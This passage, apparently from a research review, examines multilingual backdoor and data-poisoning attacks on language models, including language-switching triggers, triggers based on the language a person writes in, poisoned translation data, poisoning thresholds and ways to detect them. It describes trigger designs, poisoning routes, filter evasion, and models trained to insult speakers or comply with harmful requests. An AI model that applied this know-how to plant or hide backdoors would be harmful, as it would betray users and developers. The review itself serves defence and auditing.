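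The students changed language between messages far more often than within them. Depending on the chatbot and the topic, between 28% and 67% of them switched at least once in a conversation. A chatbot normally receives the earlier messages together with the latest one, so its input can contain a sequence of languages even if each message is in a single language. CL-Attack puts its sequence inside one text, and a model trained on such texts might or might not treat separate messages the same way. If it did, accidental activation would be much more common than one would expect from the 2.7%. Requiring the languages to appear in a particular order would also prevent fewer accidental activations, since in the conversations about food and culture the students often switched between English and Papiamentu in both directions.

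People also mix languages in ways that closely resemble a two-segment trigger. Oh and colleagues examined 335 Korean–English conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a recurring pattern of instructions in one language about a text in another, such as a request in Korean to correct an English draft. If an attacker chose "English, then Korean" as the trigger, Korean speakers who paste an English text and then ask about it in Korean would activate the backdoor. Those who ask first and paste afterwards would avoid activating it only if the model had learned the order. Oh and colleagues don't say how common such conversations are among all Korean users, so the number of people at risk is unknown.

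The risk also depends on the community. *CS-YODAS* (2026) searched a large collection of recorded speech for segments that mix languages. These made up 0.01% of segments where the main language was Russian and 6.87% where it was Hindi. The figures are rough, since the researchers estimate that about 70% of the segments they identified really were mixed and expect that they missed others, but such errors can't explain a difference of several hundredfold. People may also write differently from how they speak. A backdoor that reacted to any mixture would hardly affect Russian speakers but could affect Hindi speakers every day.

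### Is the trigger really inconspicuous?

Zheng and colleagues describe their trigger as stealthier than earlier ones. It is stealthier against filters that look for suspicious words, because no single word is out of place. A person reading the file would immediately see that a text changes language twice, though whether that looks suspicious depends on what surrounds it.

Mixed-language text is fairly common on the web. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2% of documents in a large multilingual collection combine English with German, Spanish or French. In 72% of those, or roughly 1.4% of all documents, the languages alternate without translating each other, as in forum discussions and shop reviews. A few mixed-language reviews would not stand out in data a developer collects from such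 sites.

However, ordinary mixing usually looks different from CL-Attack's. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found both Chinese and English in 0.4% of the documents in an English collection and about 51% of those in a Chinese one. In the Chinese documents, most of the mixing was single words or short phrases, often names such as "Microsoft". Whole sentences in the other language made up only about 3% of the mixed passages. A text with one segment each in Chinese, English and German would be unusual in either collection.

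It would also be easy to find automatically. To pick out likely bilingual documents, Shao and colleagues estimated the share $p_i$ of each document in each language and calculated its entropy, a measure of how evenly the languages are mixed:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A text in one language has an entropy of 0, and they examined every document above 0.1. They applied the formula to two languages at a time, but it works equally well for three. A text divided evenly among Chinese, English and German has an entropy of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which is 11 times their threshold. If 5% of a training set were mixed this way and the rest were in single languages, a simple count of the mixed texts would expose the attack, so the trigger is stealthy mainly against someone who doesn't check which languages each text contains.

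A developer might still hesitate to delete everything such a check finds. Shao and colleagues trained models with and without bilingual documents, and removing them lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. Most of the loss came from removing translated passages. Restoring only the documents that mix languages without translating raised the score to just 12.4, so removing only those documents might lower it little. These results concern pretraining, and a developer fine-tuning a model to rate reviews may have even less need for mixed text.

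Users might not recognise the planted behaviour as an attack, because models often handle mixed prompts badly anyway. In tests by Oh and colleagues, models answered in the expected language in 60.9% to 85.8% of cases when a prompt contained only a few foreign words, and in 57.9% to 68.0% when the instruction and the text were in different languages. Someone who regularly gets answers in the wrong language may take a strange reply for another mistake. This would help to hide a planted refusal or an irrelevant answer, but would do less to hide a bad review that the model rates as excellent.

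### Does the text keep its meaning?

Translating a text should alter it less than rewriting it in an archaic style, for example, which is an advantage over style triggers. How much of the meaning survives depends on the translator and the task. A clumsy translation of "breakfast was good" is still positive, so it will rarely change the right answer in a sentiment test. Translation errors matter more in question answering, because the answer may depend on a name, a number or a pronoun that refers to an earlier segment. Mistranslating one of these could make a model answer badly even if no one has poisoned it.

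A fair test also gives the triggered texts to an unpoisoned model, because the mixture of languages might confuse a model even without a backdoor. On a task with two labels, a confused model could pick the attacker's label about half the time. Confusion could not plausibly produce an attack success rate of 100%, so the classification results show a working backdoor.

The claim that the trigger suits any text also needs qualifying. A product review can usually be divided into three parts, but a six-word message leaves only two words for each language, and some of those may be names that look the same in all three. A trigger that uses a longer sequence of languages needs a longer text.

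### Triggers closer to everyday speech

CL-Attack changes language between whole segments, but many people switch within a sentence, such as when a Hindi speaker uses an English noun. An attacker could try to make this mixing the trigger. It would look more natural in the training data than three blocks of text in three languages, and far more people would set off the backdoor by accident.

Published research on such triggers is sparse. Li and colleagues list "cross-linguistic cues" among the forms that triggers now take, but in their own experiment on languages they studied transfer. CL-Attack's results don't answer the question either, because a model that recognises a switch from an English segment to a German one may not react to a single borrowed word. If it did, ordinary text could often trigger the backdoor, since about half of the documents in the Chinese collection contain some English.

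## Can the language a person writes in be the trigger?

The language a person writes in can be the trigger. In *BadLingual*, Wang and colleagues trained models to insult people who wrote in German, French or Italian while still answering English questions. The backdoor worked well on the kind of question the models saw in training, but much less reliably on other kinds. The study leaves open whether a backdoor triggered by German would also be triggered by Dutch.

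The attacker in this study is a provider who trains a model and publishes it or runs it as a service. Using a language as the trigger takes more control over the training data than using a phrase. Clean German examples contradict a backdoor triggered by German itself, but not one triggered by a particular German phrase. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on English data and translating a small share of it into the trigger language, so every example in that language was poisoned. Someone who added the same examples to a dataset with plenty of clean German would probably get a model that insulted German speakers only occasionally.

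### Insults and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues began with two classification tasks, judging film reviews and sorting news by topic. They poisoned 5% of all training examples and tried seven trigger languages on mBERT and Llama 3.1 8B. The models gave the attacker's label to between 96.2% and 99.9% of inputs in the trigger language. Accuracy in English fell by at most about one percentage point.

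They then attacked four base models that answer questions, using German, French and Italian as triggers. They planted two behaviours: stating that speakers of the trigger language are less intelligent, and choosing option A whatever the question. The table shows the lowest and highest attack success rates (ASRs) among the six combinations of language and behaviour.

| Model | Everyday knowledge | Social situations | School science |
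|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 85.1–96.7% | 74.4–97.3% | 25.5–62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9–98.8% | 76.4–98.3% | 84.0–96.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5–97.4% | 90.2–98.9% | 71.9–94.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 87.8–98.1% | 89.8–99.1% | 84.7–92.7% |

The attack success rate was above 90% in 46 of the 72 cases. GLM-4 did far worse than the other models on the science questions, and the study doesn't explain why.

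The figures for option A probably overstate the attack's effect. On a test with four options, an unpoisoned model picks A about a quarter of the time, often because A is correct, and the researchers don't report subtracting these cases. GLM-4 chose A on 39.5% to 48.4% of the science questions, not very far above that level.

The side effects in English were also larger than in the classification tasks. Accuracy on English questions ranged from 8 points lower to 9 points higher than that of models trained on clean data. When the researchers instead planted a sentence refusing to serve German speakers, with German as the trigger, GLM-4's accuracy on English science questions fell from 85.3% to 69.2%, a drop that English speakers might well notice.

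### Unfamiliar tasks

People ask chatbots about many subjects, so a backdoor that works on only one kind of question would miss most of its targets. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B using everyday-knowledge questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset, then tested it on five other tasks.

| Trigger language | Everyday knowledge (used in training) | Social situations | Physical tasks | Maths problems | Yes/no questions | School science |
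|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.6% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 63.0% | 8.4% | 74.1% |
| German | 97.8% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 49.7% | 6.4% | 69.6% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 8.0% | 3.8% | 41.6% | 6.6% | 72.1% |

A trigger based on language alone should work whatever a person writes, but this model had learned to react to a language combined with certain kinds of question. Similar formats explain only part of the pattern, because the backdoor was often set off by maths problems as well as by science questions, and only the science questions are multiple-choice like the training questions.

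The researchers then trained three chat models further on general conversation in the trigger language, which widened the effect in most cases. The table gives the average ASR over all six tasks before and after this training.

| Model | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% → 55.8% | 40.5% → 77.9% | 29.1% → 23.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.0% → 67.8% | 66.8% → 88.6% | 43.2% → 54.2% |
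| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.0% → 16.0% | 16.7% → 24.8% | 13.8% → 38.4% |

The study's abstract gives only the best gain, 37.35 percentage points for French on Llama. Across the nine settings, the average rose by 12 points, from 37.6% to 49.6%, and in two settings the backdoor became less effective. The strongest result was for French on DeepSeek, where the ASR ranged from 79.0% to 94.4% across the six tasks. A provider who tried this would therefore have had results that varied widely by model and language.

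Qwen2.5 was the most resistant of the three. Wang and colleagues noticed that the poisoned model often answered in Chinese when they prompted it in other languages, and they suspect that Chinese dominated its instruction tuning.

Comparisons between French and Italian need some caution because the paper swaps the two language labels on its sample sentences from the further training. If the training data had the same error, it could have affected the results for both languages.

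### How precise is the trigger?

Wang and colleagues describe the attack as precise, because only people who use the trigger language should see the planted behaviour. Their evidence is how often English questions set off the backdoor by mistake in the question-answering experiments. The rate was 1.8% or lower in 71 of the 72 cases, and it was usually zero.

In the remaining case, DeepSeek with German as the trigger, the rate was 40.5%. That is hard to reconcile with the model's 54.6% accuracy on the same English questions. If the insult had replaced the answer in those cases, the model would have needed to get about 92% of the other questions right, but the version trained on clean data got only 59.2% right overall. The backdoored model may have given both an answer and an insult, or the measurement may be wrong. Either way, the paper's statement that the rate was "basically 0%" in all settings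 doesn't match this result.

The researchers didn't measure false activations for the chat models, but accuracy on English questions fell by less than three percentage points, which suggests that the models rarely answered them with insults.

None of these tests shows how the model treats people who write in a third language. The appendices report tests of 12 languages as triggers on Llama 3.1, and most reached an ASR of about 90%, except Mongolian and Thai. But normal behaviour was again measured only in English. A model that insulted everyone who didn't write in English would have got the same scores as one that insulted only people who wrote in German. The training data also fit both rules, since they contained only English and the trigger language.

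A simplified linear model gives an idea of how far such a backdoor might leak. Suppose a model represents each language by a vector of the same length, and the English vector is at right angles to the others. A simple detector that separates German from English will point from the English vector towards the German one. If we count its response to English as zero, then

$$\frac{\text{response to a third language}}{\text{response to German}} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

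where $r$ is the cosine similarity between the third language's vector and the German one. A language with no resemblance to German would still get half the German response, because the detector has partly learned to recognise the absence of English. A language with a similarity of 0.6 would get 80%. Whether that is enough to produce an insult depends on the model's threshold. Nobody has fitted this calculation to a real model, but it shows why English is a poor choice as the only comparison.

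The researchers suggest that English accuracy held up because English shares few tokens with the trigger language. If so, a backdoor could leak into languages related to its target. For example, one aimed at Italian could affect Spanish, which shares more words with it.

A study that didn't involve a backdoor gives some evidence that learned behaviour spreads in this way. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on Simplified Chinese news scripted by the Chinese state. The model's answers about China then became more favourable to the government in other languages too. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. Traditional Chinese also shares the most tokens with Simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. A backdoor aimed at mainland China might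 therefore also reach readers in Taiwan, and perhaps in Japan.

However, a backdoor can stay mostly within one language even when that language has close relatives, as it did with Aya in the toxicity experiments by Beniwal and colleagues. Unlike *BadLingual*, those experiments included clean data in all the other languages.

A proper test of precision would use the same kind of grid as research on transfer and include closely related languages, such as Dutch for a German trigger and Spanish for an Italian one.

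### How can one model support both kinds of backdoor?

A model's internal states carry information about both meaning and language, so the attacker's training data influence which of the two the model learns to use as the trigger.

He and colleagues used triggers with the same meaning in two languages, and the backdoor spread to several others. Wang and colleagues kept the language constant, but when they trained on only one type of question, the backdoor often failed on other types. Training on general conversation, which covers more varied content, seems to have helped. On the five tasks other than everyday knowledge, Llama's average ASR across the three trigger languages was 29.6% after training on everyday-knowledge questions and 39.7% after training on conversation, before any further training. This is only suggestive, because the two experiments differed in other ways and performance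 on the science questions got worse.

A multilingual model already tracks which language it is reading. The hard part of using a language as the trigger is training the model to give the same response to every kind of request in that language, including requests it strongly tends to answer another way.

### From a language to its speakers

Wang and colleagues argue that a language is closely tied to the people who speak it, so an attacker can use it to choose victims. They calculate that a backdoor triggered by Chinese could affect about 1.041 billion people, which is 91.34% of the world's 1.14 billion Chinese speakers. But 91.34% is the share of test questions on which the attack worked, not the share of people it would reach. Almost any Chinese speaker who asked the model several similar questions would encounter the backdoor, so the number of people affected depends mostly on how many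 use the model.

This calculation also overstates how reliably a language identifies a group, because bilingual people may not write to a chatbot in the language the attacker expects. Many of the students whose chats Bush and colleagues recorded switched language partway through a conversation. Someone who switched from German to English would escape a backdoor triggered by German. They could also discover it by asking the same question in both languages and comparing the answers.

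People outside the group would also set off the backdoor. An English speaker practising German would receive the insult, and so might a translator who pasted in a German letter. The translator's prompt could contain an English instruction followed by a long German text, and Wang and colleagues didn't test inputs like that. The last word of such a prompt affects which language a model without a backdoor answers in, so the order of instruction and text could also affect whether the backdoor is triggered.

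Many languages are spoken in several countries, so an attacker who used French as the trigger to insult people in France would also reach French speakers in Belgium, Canada and much of Africa. When Waight and colleagues needed languages that could represent a single country, they accepted only those with at least 70% of their speakers living there. The 37 countries they examined include Italy but neither Germany nor France, so by this standard Italian is the only one of the three main trigger languages in *BadLingual* that represents one country.

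Wang and colleagues expect few attackers to use English as a trigger, because 1.135 billion people speak it as a second language and many of them would trigger the backdoor without being its intended targets. The same problem applies on a smaller scale to French, Spanish, Arabic and other languages that people learn for work or school.

Models can also respond differently to varieties of the same language. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared the effects of dialect with those of a stated identity in two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Dialect affected safety behaviour in Gemma but apparently not in Qwen, which suggests that the effect comes from particular training methods. Script can matter too. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) classified 2.42% of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Traditional Chinese as propaganda, and the rate was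 higher in Simplified Chinese. If ordinary training can produce such differences, an attacker might be able to target a dialect. A backdoor trained in standard German might also fail to activate when someone writes in Swiss German. No published test of either case has turned up.

The test questions in *BadLingual* don't represent real speakers' messages well. Wang and colleagues produced them by machine-translating English datasets. A native speaker's messages may be shorter, contain slang and mistakes, or mix in English words. The models may have partly learned to recognise translated text, in which case the attack success rates would be too high for the native speakers the attack is supposed to target.

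### Telling a planted difference from an ordinary one

A large difference in how a model treats speakers of different languages doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 neutral prompts in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Race and ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts about a "Black person". Google's Gemini refused nothing in either language. GPT-5.2's refusals look just like the effect of a language-identity trigger, but the paper gives a more ordinary explanation, that developers do most of their safety training in English and the model has learned to react to particular English wording.

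Ordinary training can make a model's behaviour depend on a narrow condition. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture containing only 5% insecure code could seem well behaved in standard tests. Harmful behaviour reappeared when the researchers asked the models to format their answers like Python code, which resembled the training data but which nobody had chosen as a trigger.

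#### Slanted answers in Chinese

The best-studied differences between languages concern China. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When asked about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. It agreed with 7% when asked in English and very few when asked in Spanish or Arabic. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap in models that also process images. Their answers followed the state's framing for 15.98% of Chinese prompts and 5.85% of English ones. Outright refusals were slightly less common in Chinese.

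Deliberate tuning could explain these measurements, but so could slanted training data. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training collection overlapped heavily with news that the state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. In the experiment with Llama 2, they trained separate versions on scripted news, other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

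To check commercial models, Waight and colleagues had nine research assistants compare GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. GPT-3.5 comes from an American company with no obvious reason to plant such a difference. Waight and colleagues compare the process to data poisoning but point out that it doesn't require intent.

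Messing, a co-author, dates those tests to 2023 and 2024 and reports that newer models complete phrases from state media at higher rates. The issue extends beyond China. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries, in 114 languages, in the data that developers use for pretraining.

Comparing models from different developers can help separate these explanations. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models it tested were more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English, whether they came from China, the US or Europe. That pattern could come from training data that many developers share, but not from a backdoor planted by one provider. The paper itself reports only an association.

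*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model which predicts text into an assistant, and instead attributes most geopolitical bias to that stage. Its results on the effect of language are inconclusive. Five of the post-trained models moved towards China's position when the prompt was in Chinese and two moved away, a split that could easily happen by chance. Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also didn't reliably shift the models' positions more after post-training than before. With only seven models, though, the study could have missed a real effect.

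*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek was more biased in English than in Chinese by 40 percentage points. This is harder to attribute to training data, because Chinese state views should be more common in Chinese data. The paper suggests that the developer may have tuned English answers for foreign readers, but it calls this speculative and says it can't rule out other causes. None of these studies shows a planted backdoor.

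#### What an auditor could check

The content of the answers gives better clues than the size of the gap.

| Check | Language-identity trigger | Poor training in the language | Slanted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which requests are affected? | Many unrelated ones | Mostly difficult ones | Mostly certain topics |
| What do the bad answers have in common? | The same planted response | Little, as the mistakes vary | A consistent point of view |
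| How does the model do on simple requests? | Still badly | Usually well | Usually well |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A planted insult in reply to a recipe request would be easy to recognise, but the backdoor that Wang and colleagues trained on everyday-knowledge questions affected only some tasks, so it could look like a weakness in those subjects. Slanted answers can also appear where they aren't expected. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, even when the questions concerned other countries. The topic set off this behaviour, and the language made it stronger.

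A backdoor that makes the model choose option A is the hardest to detect, because users would only see a model that makes mistakes in their language. An auditor could ask the same question several times with the options in a different order. A model that can answer the question will choose the correct answer wherever it appears, and one that can't will often change its choice. A backdoored model will keep choosing A. Weak models sometimes favour one position too, so the auditor should compare the result with those in other languages the model handles about equally well.

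The behaviour is easier to find when the trigger is a language than when it is a secret phrase, because an auditor can test every language a model supports but can't try every possible sentence. Even for German on Qwen2.5, where the average ASR was only 16%, thirty questions spread evenly over the six tasks would almost certainly produce at least one planted response. The choice of questions matters more than the number. Thirty questions about physical tasks would have had about a one in four chance of missing the first German backdoor in Llama, which had an ASR of 4.6% on those tasks.

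Tests of a model's answers can't establish intent, however many languages they cover. An auditor also needs the training data and a record of who added what. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the data would quickly show intent, because every German example ends in the same insult or the same letter. State-scripted news is harder to trace because most of it reached the training data through other websites. Waight and colleagues found that only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

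## How much poisoned data is needed, and where could it enter?

A few hundred tampered examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in a model trained on billions of words. Whether it spreads to other languages seems to depend less on the number of examples than on which languages they are in. Tampered data could enter through instructions that outsiders contribute, a fine-tuning service, or web pages that developers collect for pretraining. An attacker could also publish a model that already contains the backdoor.

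### Four ways in

| Route | What the attacker controls | What other people control |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed instruction data | Some of the examples | The rest of the data, the filtering, the training and the testing |
| Fine-tuning service | All the fine-tuning data | The original model, the training process and the provider's safety checks |
| Web text for pretraining | Some of the pages | Which pages the developer keeps, and all later training |
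| Published model | The data, the training and the finished parameters | Whether anyone uses the model, and how they alter it |

For their BLOOM experiments, He and colleagues assumed an attacker who contributes to a collaborative annotation project and has no say in training or deployment. Beniwal and colleagues also tampered with part of a fine-tuning set, as did Zheng and colleagues, so their results are relevant to this route. However, Beniwal and colleagues searched over several training settings, which an outside contributor couldn't do.

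The attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A customer gets a separate, altered copy of the model, and everyone else's version stays the same. An attacker would therefore have to build a product on the altered copy and attract users to it. A company could also create a backdoored copy by accident if it uploaded data that someone else had tampered with.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mainly studied web text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open pretraining collection. In their machine-translation study, Wang and colleagues (not the *BadLingual* team) also assume that the attacker publishes text online and waits for developers to collect it. Gaperon's own developers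 added its triggers during pretraining, so this case doesn't show that an outsider could do the same.

*BadLingual* assumes a dishonest provider who publishes a model or runs it as a service, and so doesn't need to get poisoned data past anyone. Li and colleagues describe two other ways to tamper with published models. An attacker can share a malicious adapter, a small file of extra parameters that users merge into a model they already have, or edit a model's parameters directly, which takes only about 15 examples. When Li and colleagues tried one editing method on three recent models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, its ASR ranged from 0% to 40%, although the method's inventors had reported nearly perfect results on GPT-2.

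### Poisoning rates in BLOOM

He et al. poisoned 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of both the Spanish and the Indonesian data, or 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of the 60,000 training examples in total. The average attack success rate generally rose with the poisoning rate but levelled off at 20% poisoning.

The table compares the lowest rate with the 20% rate. The minimum values for the ten untouched languages assume that the backdoor worked every time in both Spanish and Indonesian.

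| Planted behaviour | 0.8% of all data: 12 languages | 0.8% of all data: ten untouched | 3.3% of all data: 12 languages | 3.3% of all data: ten untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in English | Above 65% | At least 58% | 74.7% | 69.7% |
| Hateful phrase | Above 40% | At least 28% | 61.6% | 53.9% |
| Refusal in the user's language | Above 40% | At least 28% | 57.4% | 49.0% |

Refusals in English were the least sensitive to the amount of poisoned data. Cutting the number of poisoned examples to a quarter lowered their average by less than 10 percentage points.

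The plateau probably reflects the mix of languages in the average. At the 20% rate, the hateful phrase already had an ASR of 97.4% across the seven languages in BLOOM's pretraining, so extra poison could add little there. Most of the room for a higher ASR was in the other five languages, where more examples in Spanish and Indonesian would do little to help BLOOM recognise the trigger.

These experiments can't show whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters more. The training set always had 60,000 examples, so the two rose together.

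### Why the number can matter more than the share

To separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

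The backdoor was meant to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. Its effect was measured by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

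For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text, and one person could write that many. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker could control 0.1% of the text, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, more than most attackers could place.

A simple calculation shows how the share can shrink without weakening the attack. If a model trains once on $n$ examples and $N$ of them are poisoned, the poisoned share is $p = N/n$. The number of training steps is proportional to $n$, so the total influence of the poison is roughly proportional to

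$$n \times p = N$$

Adding clean text lowers the poisoned share of the data but also lengthens training, and the two effects cancel out, assuming the clean text doesn't undo what the model learned from the poisoned text. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the model's response to the trigger, although long training without any poison can still weaken it.

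Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer English questions in German after a trigger. Its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these results is

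$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{c^{N}}, \qquad c \approx 0.9$$

According to this formula, increasing a dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be used to predict outcomes for much larger datasets.

The "near-constant" number of poisoned examples still differs between attacks. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, the number needed for an ASR of 80% varied from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each training step changed the model. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later training on clean data mostly removed the backdoor. Outside contributors normally don't control the strength of the training steps or the order of the data.

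#### Surviving later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining must also survive the later stages that turn the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues say they haven't shown an attack that does so under realistic conditions. They simulated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero on Pythia, an open model. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer wouldn't know about, so it may make backdoors look easier to remove than they are.

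### Does the language-switching experiment show transfer?

Souly and colleagues took a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters that was halfway through pretraining and continued its training with poisoned text. The poisoned text switched from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

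The planted behaviour was producing German text. The trigger was always the same Latin words in English text, as in the Gaperon studies, so it was not tested in German text.

Pythia seems to have learned a narrow backdoor. When the researchers tried phrases that resembled the trigger, the model usually continued in English. Right after heavy poisoning, it did react to some of them, but it reacted much less after further training on clean text. A backdoor tied this closely to particular words would probably not respond to their translations.

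Nobody has tested whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples is also enough for a backdoor to transfer between languages. The BLOOM results suggest that the number alone is a poor predictor of transfer, since 500 poisoned examples divided between two languages spread the hateful phrase further than 1,000 in either language alone. An attacker could therefore have more than enough examples to plant a backdoor in one language but still fail to reach another.

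### Poisoned translations

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use a language pair with little data to affect one with plenty. They trained systems on almost 99 million sentence pairs to translate among English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil in all 30 directions. They inserted 1,024 tampered pairs into the roughly 430,000 Malay–Javanese pairs and did not alter the Indonesian–English data, which had about 54 million. They then checked whether certain Indonesian words produced the attacker's chosen words in English, such as an insult in front of a scientist's name.

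The tampered pairs were built in three ways. The ranges below cover systems trained from scratch and systems that started from an existing translation model.

| Type of tampering | ASR, Malay to Javanese | ASR, Indonesian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and planted word inserted at random | 14.3–17.7% | 13.1–13.8% |
| Correct translation replaced by the planted word | 39.4–39.8% | 13.2–13.3% |
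| Indonesian–English sentences filed as Malay–Javanese | 27.4–29.6% | 16.9–19.9% |

The study's headline attack success rate of 20% comes from sentences labeled with the wrong language. It is weak evidence of transfer between languages, because the tampered text was actually in Indonesian and English. The other two methods had success rates of about 13%.

Even those two methods in effect used a fixed trigger, because the Indonesian trigger and the English word it produced were the same strings in the poisoned data and in the tests. An experiment with Tamil, which has its own script, supports this interpretation. With Tamil words as triggers in the Tamil–Javanese data, the ASR was close to 90% from Tamil to Javanese and about 62% from Tamil to English or Indonesian, but 0% from English to Indonesian. The backdoor spread to new output languages, but words with the same meaning in another script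 didn't activate it.

More poisoned data strengthened the attack from Malay to Javanese but had little effect on most other pairs, where the ASR stayed between 20% and 30% in this part of the study. As with the plateau in BLOOM, adding more examples in the same languages seems to have been a poor way to extend the backdoor.

The results also show when clean data can hinder an attack. With 4,096 tampered pairs, the average ASR from Indonesian to English was 32.0% for Indonesian nouns that Malay doesn't share and 19.3% for nouns that exist in both languages. For numbers, it was at most 3.0%. Wang and colleagues think that words with many clean examples are harder to attack because those examples keep teaching the correct translation. It is therefore most plausible that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when the trigger hardly ever appears in clean data. This shouldn't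 be expected for a common word, or for a language-identity trigger when the training data include plenty of clean text in that language.

These are also older, specialised translation systems that cover only six languages. A general-purpose chatbot might behave differently.

### Are small languages an easier way in?

Wang et al. and He et al. both argue that attackers could insert poisoned text in languages with little data, because fewer people can check the text and filters work less well. This is plausible, but the evidence that these languages are easier to poison is stronger than the evidence that a backdoor would then reach other languages.

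Poor data quality is a weakness because tampered text can easily pass for ordinary noise. Both teams cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found that some collections of web text contained no usable sentences in certain small languages. About 9% of the content in CCAligned, a large collection of matched sentences, was in the wrong language.

Wang and colleagues tested two common filters on their poisoned Malay–Javanese data. One checks whether each sentence is in the right language, and the other checks whether the two sentences in a pair have similar meanings. Each filter removed the worst-scoring 20% of all pairs. The language filter kept 76% of the pairs with randomly inserted words, close to the 80% of clean pairs it kept. It kept almost all the pairs in which the planted word replaced the correct translation. The researchers had generated those sentences with GPT-3.5-turbo,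 and the output was often cleaner than the genuine data. Only the misfiled sentences stood out, and the language filter still kept half of them. The filters separated tampered text from clean text more often in Indonesian–English, where the genuine data were better.

The claim about reviewers has less evidence behind it, because neither team measured how carefully people check data in different languages. A small dataset is also easier to inspect. Suppose an attacker needs 250 tampered examples regardless of the dataset's size. In a dataset of 5,000, they make up 5%, and someone who reads 60 random examples has only about a 5% chance of missing them all. In a dataset of 500,000, that chance is about 97%. So a small dataset may be safer than a large one if even one competent person reads it, though it may be less safe if nobody does.

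Transfer between languages is the larger obstacle. BLOOM was not pretrained on German or Thai, and backdoors taught to it in those languages hardly spread to others. In one set of tests on Gemma, backdoors taught in Hindi had almost no effect in other languages.

Weak knowledge of the source language doesn't always prevent transfer. BLOOM wasn't pretrained on Russian or Japanese, yet the backdoor spread from each of them to at least one other language. Refusals taught in Thai spread widely to other languages in GPT-4o but hardly at all in GPT-3.5-turbo. As models get better at smaller languages, weak knowledge of those languages may stop limiting transfer faster than data quality improves.

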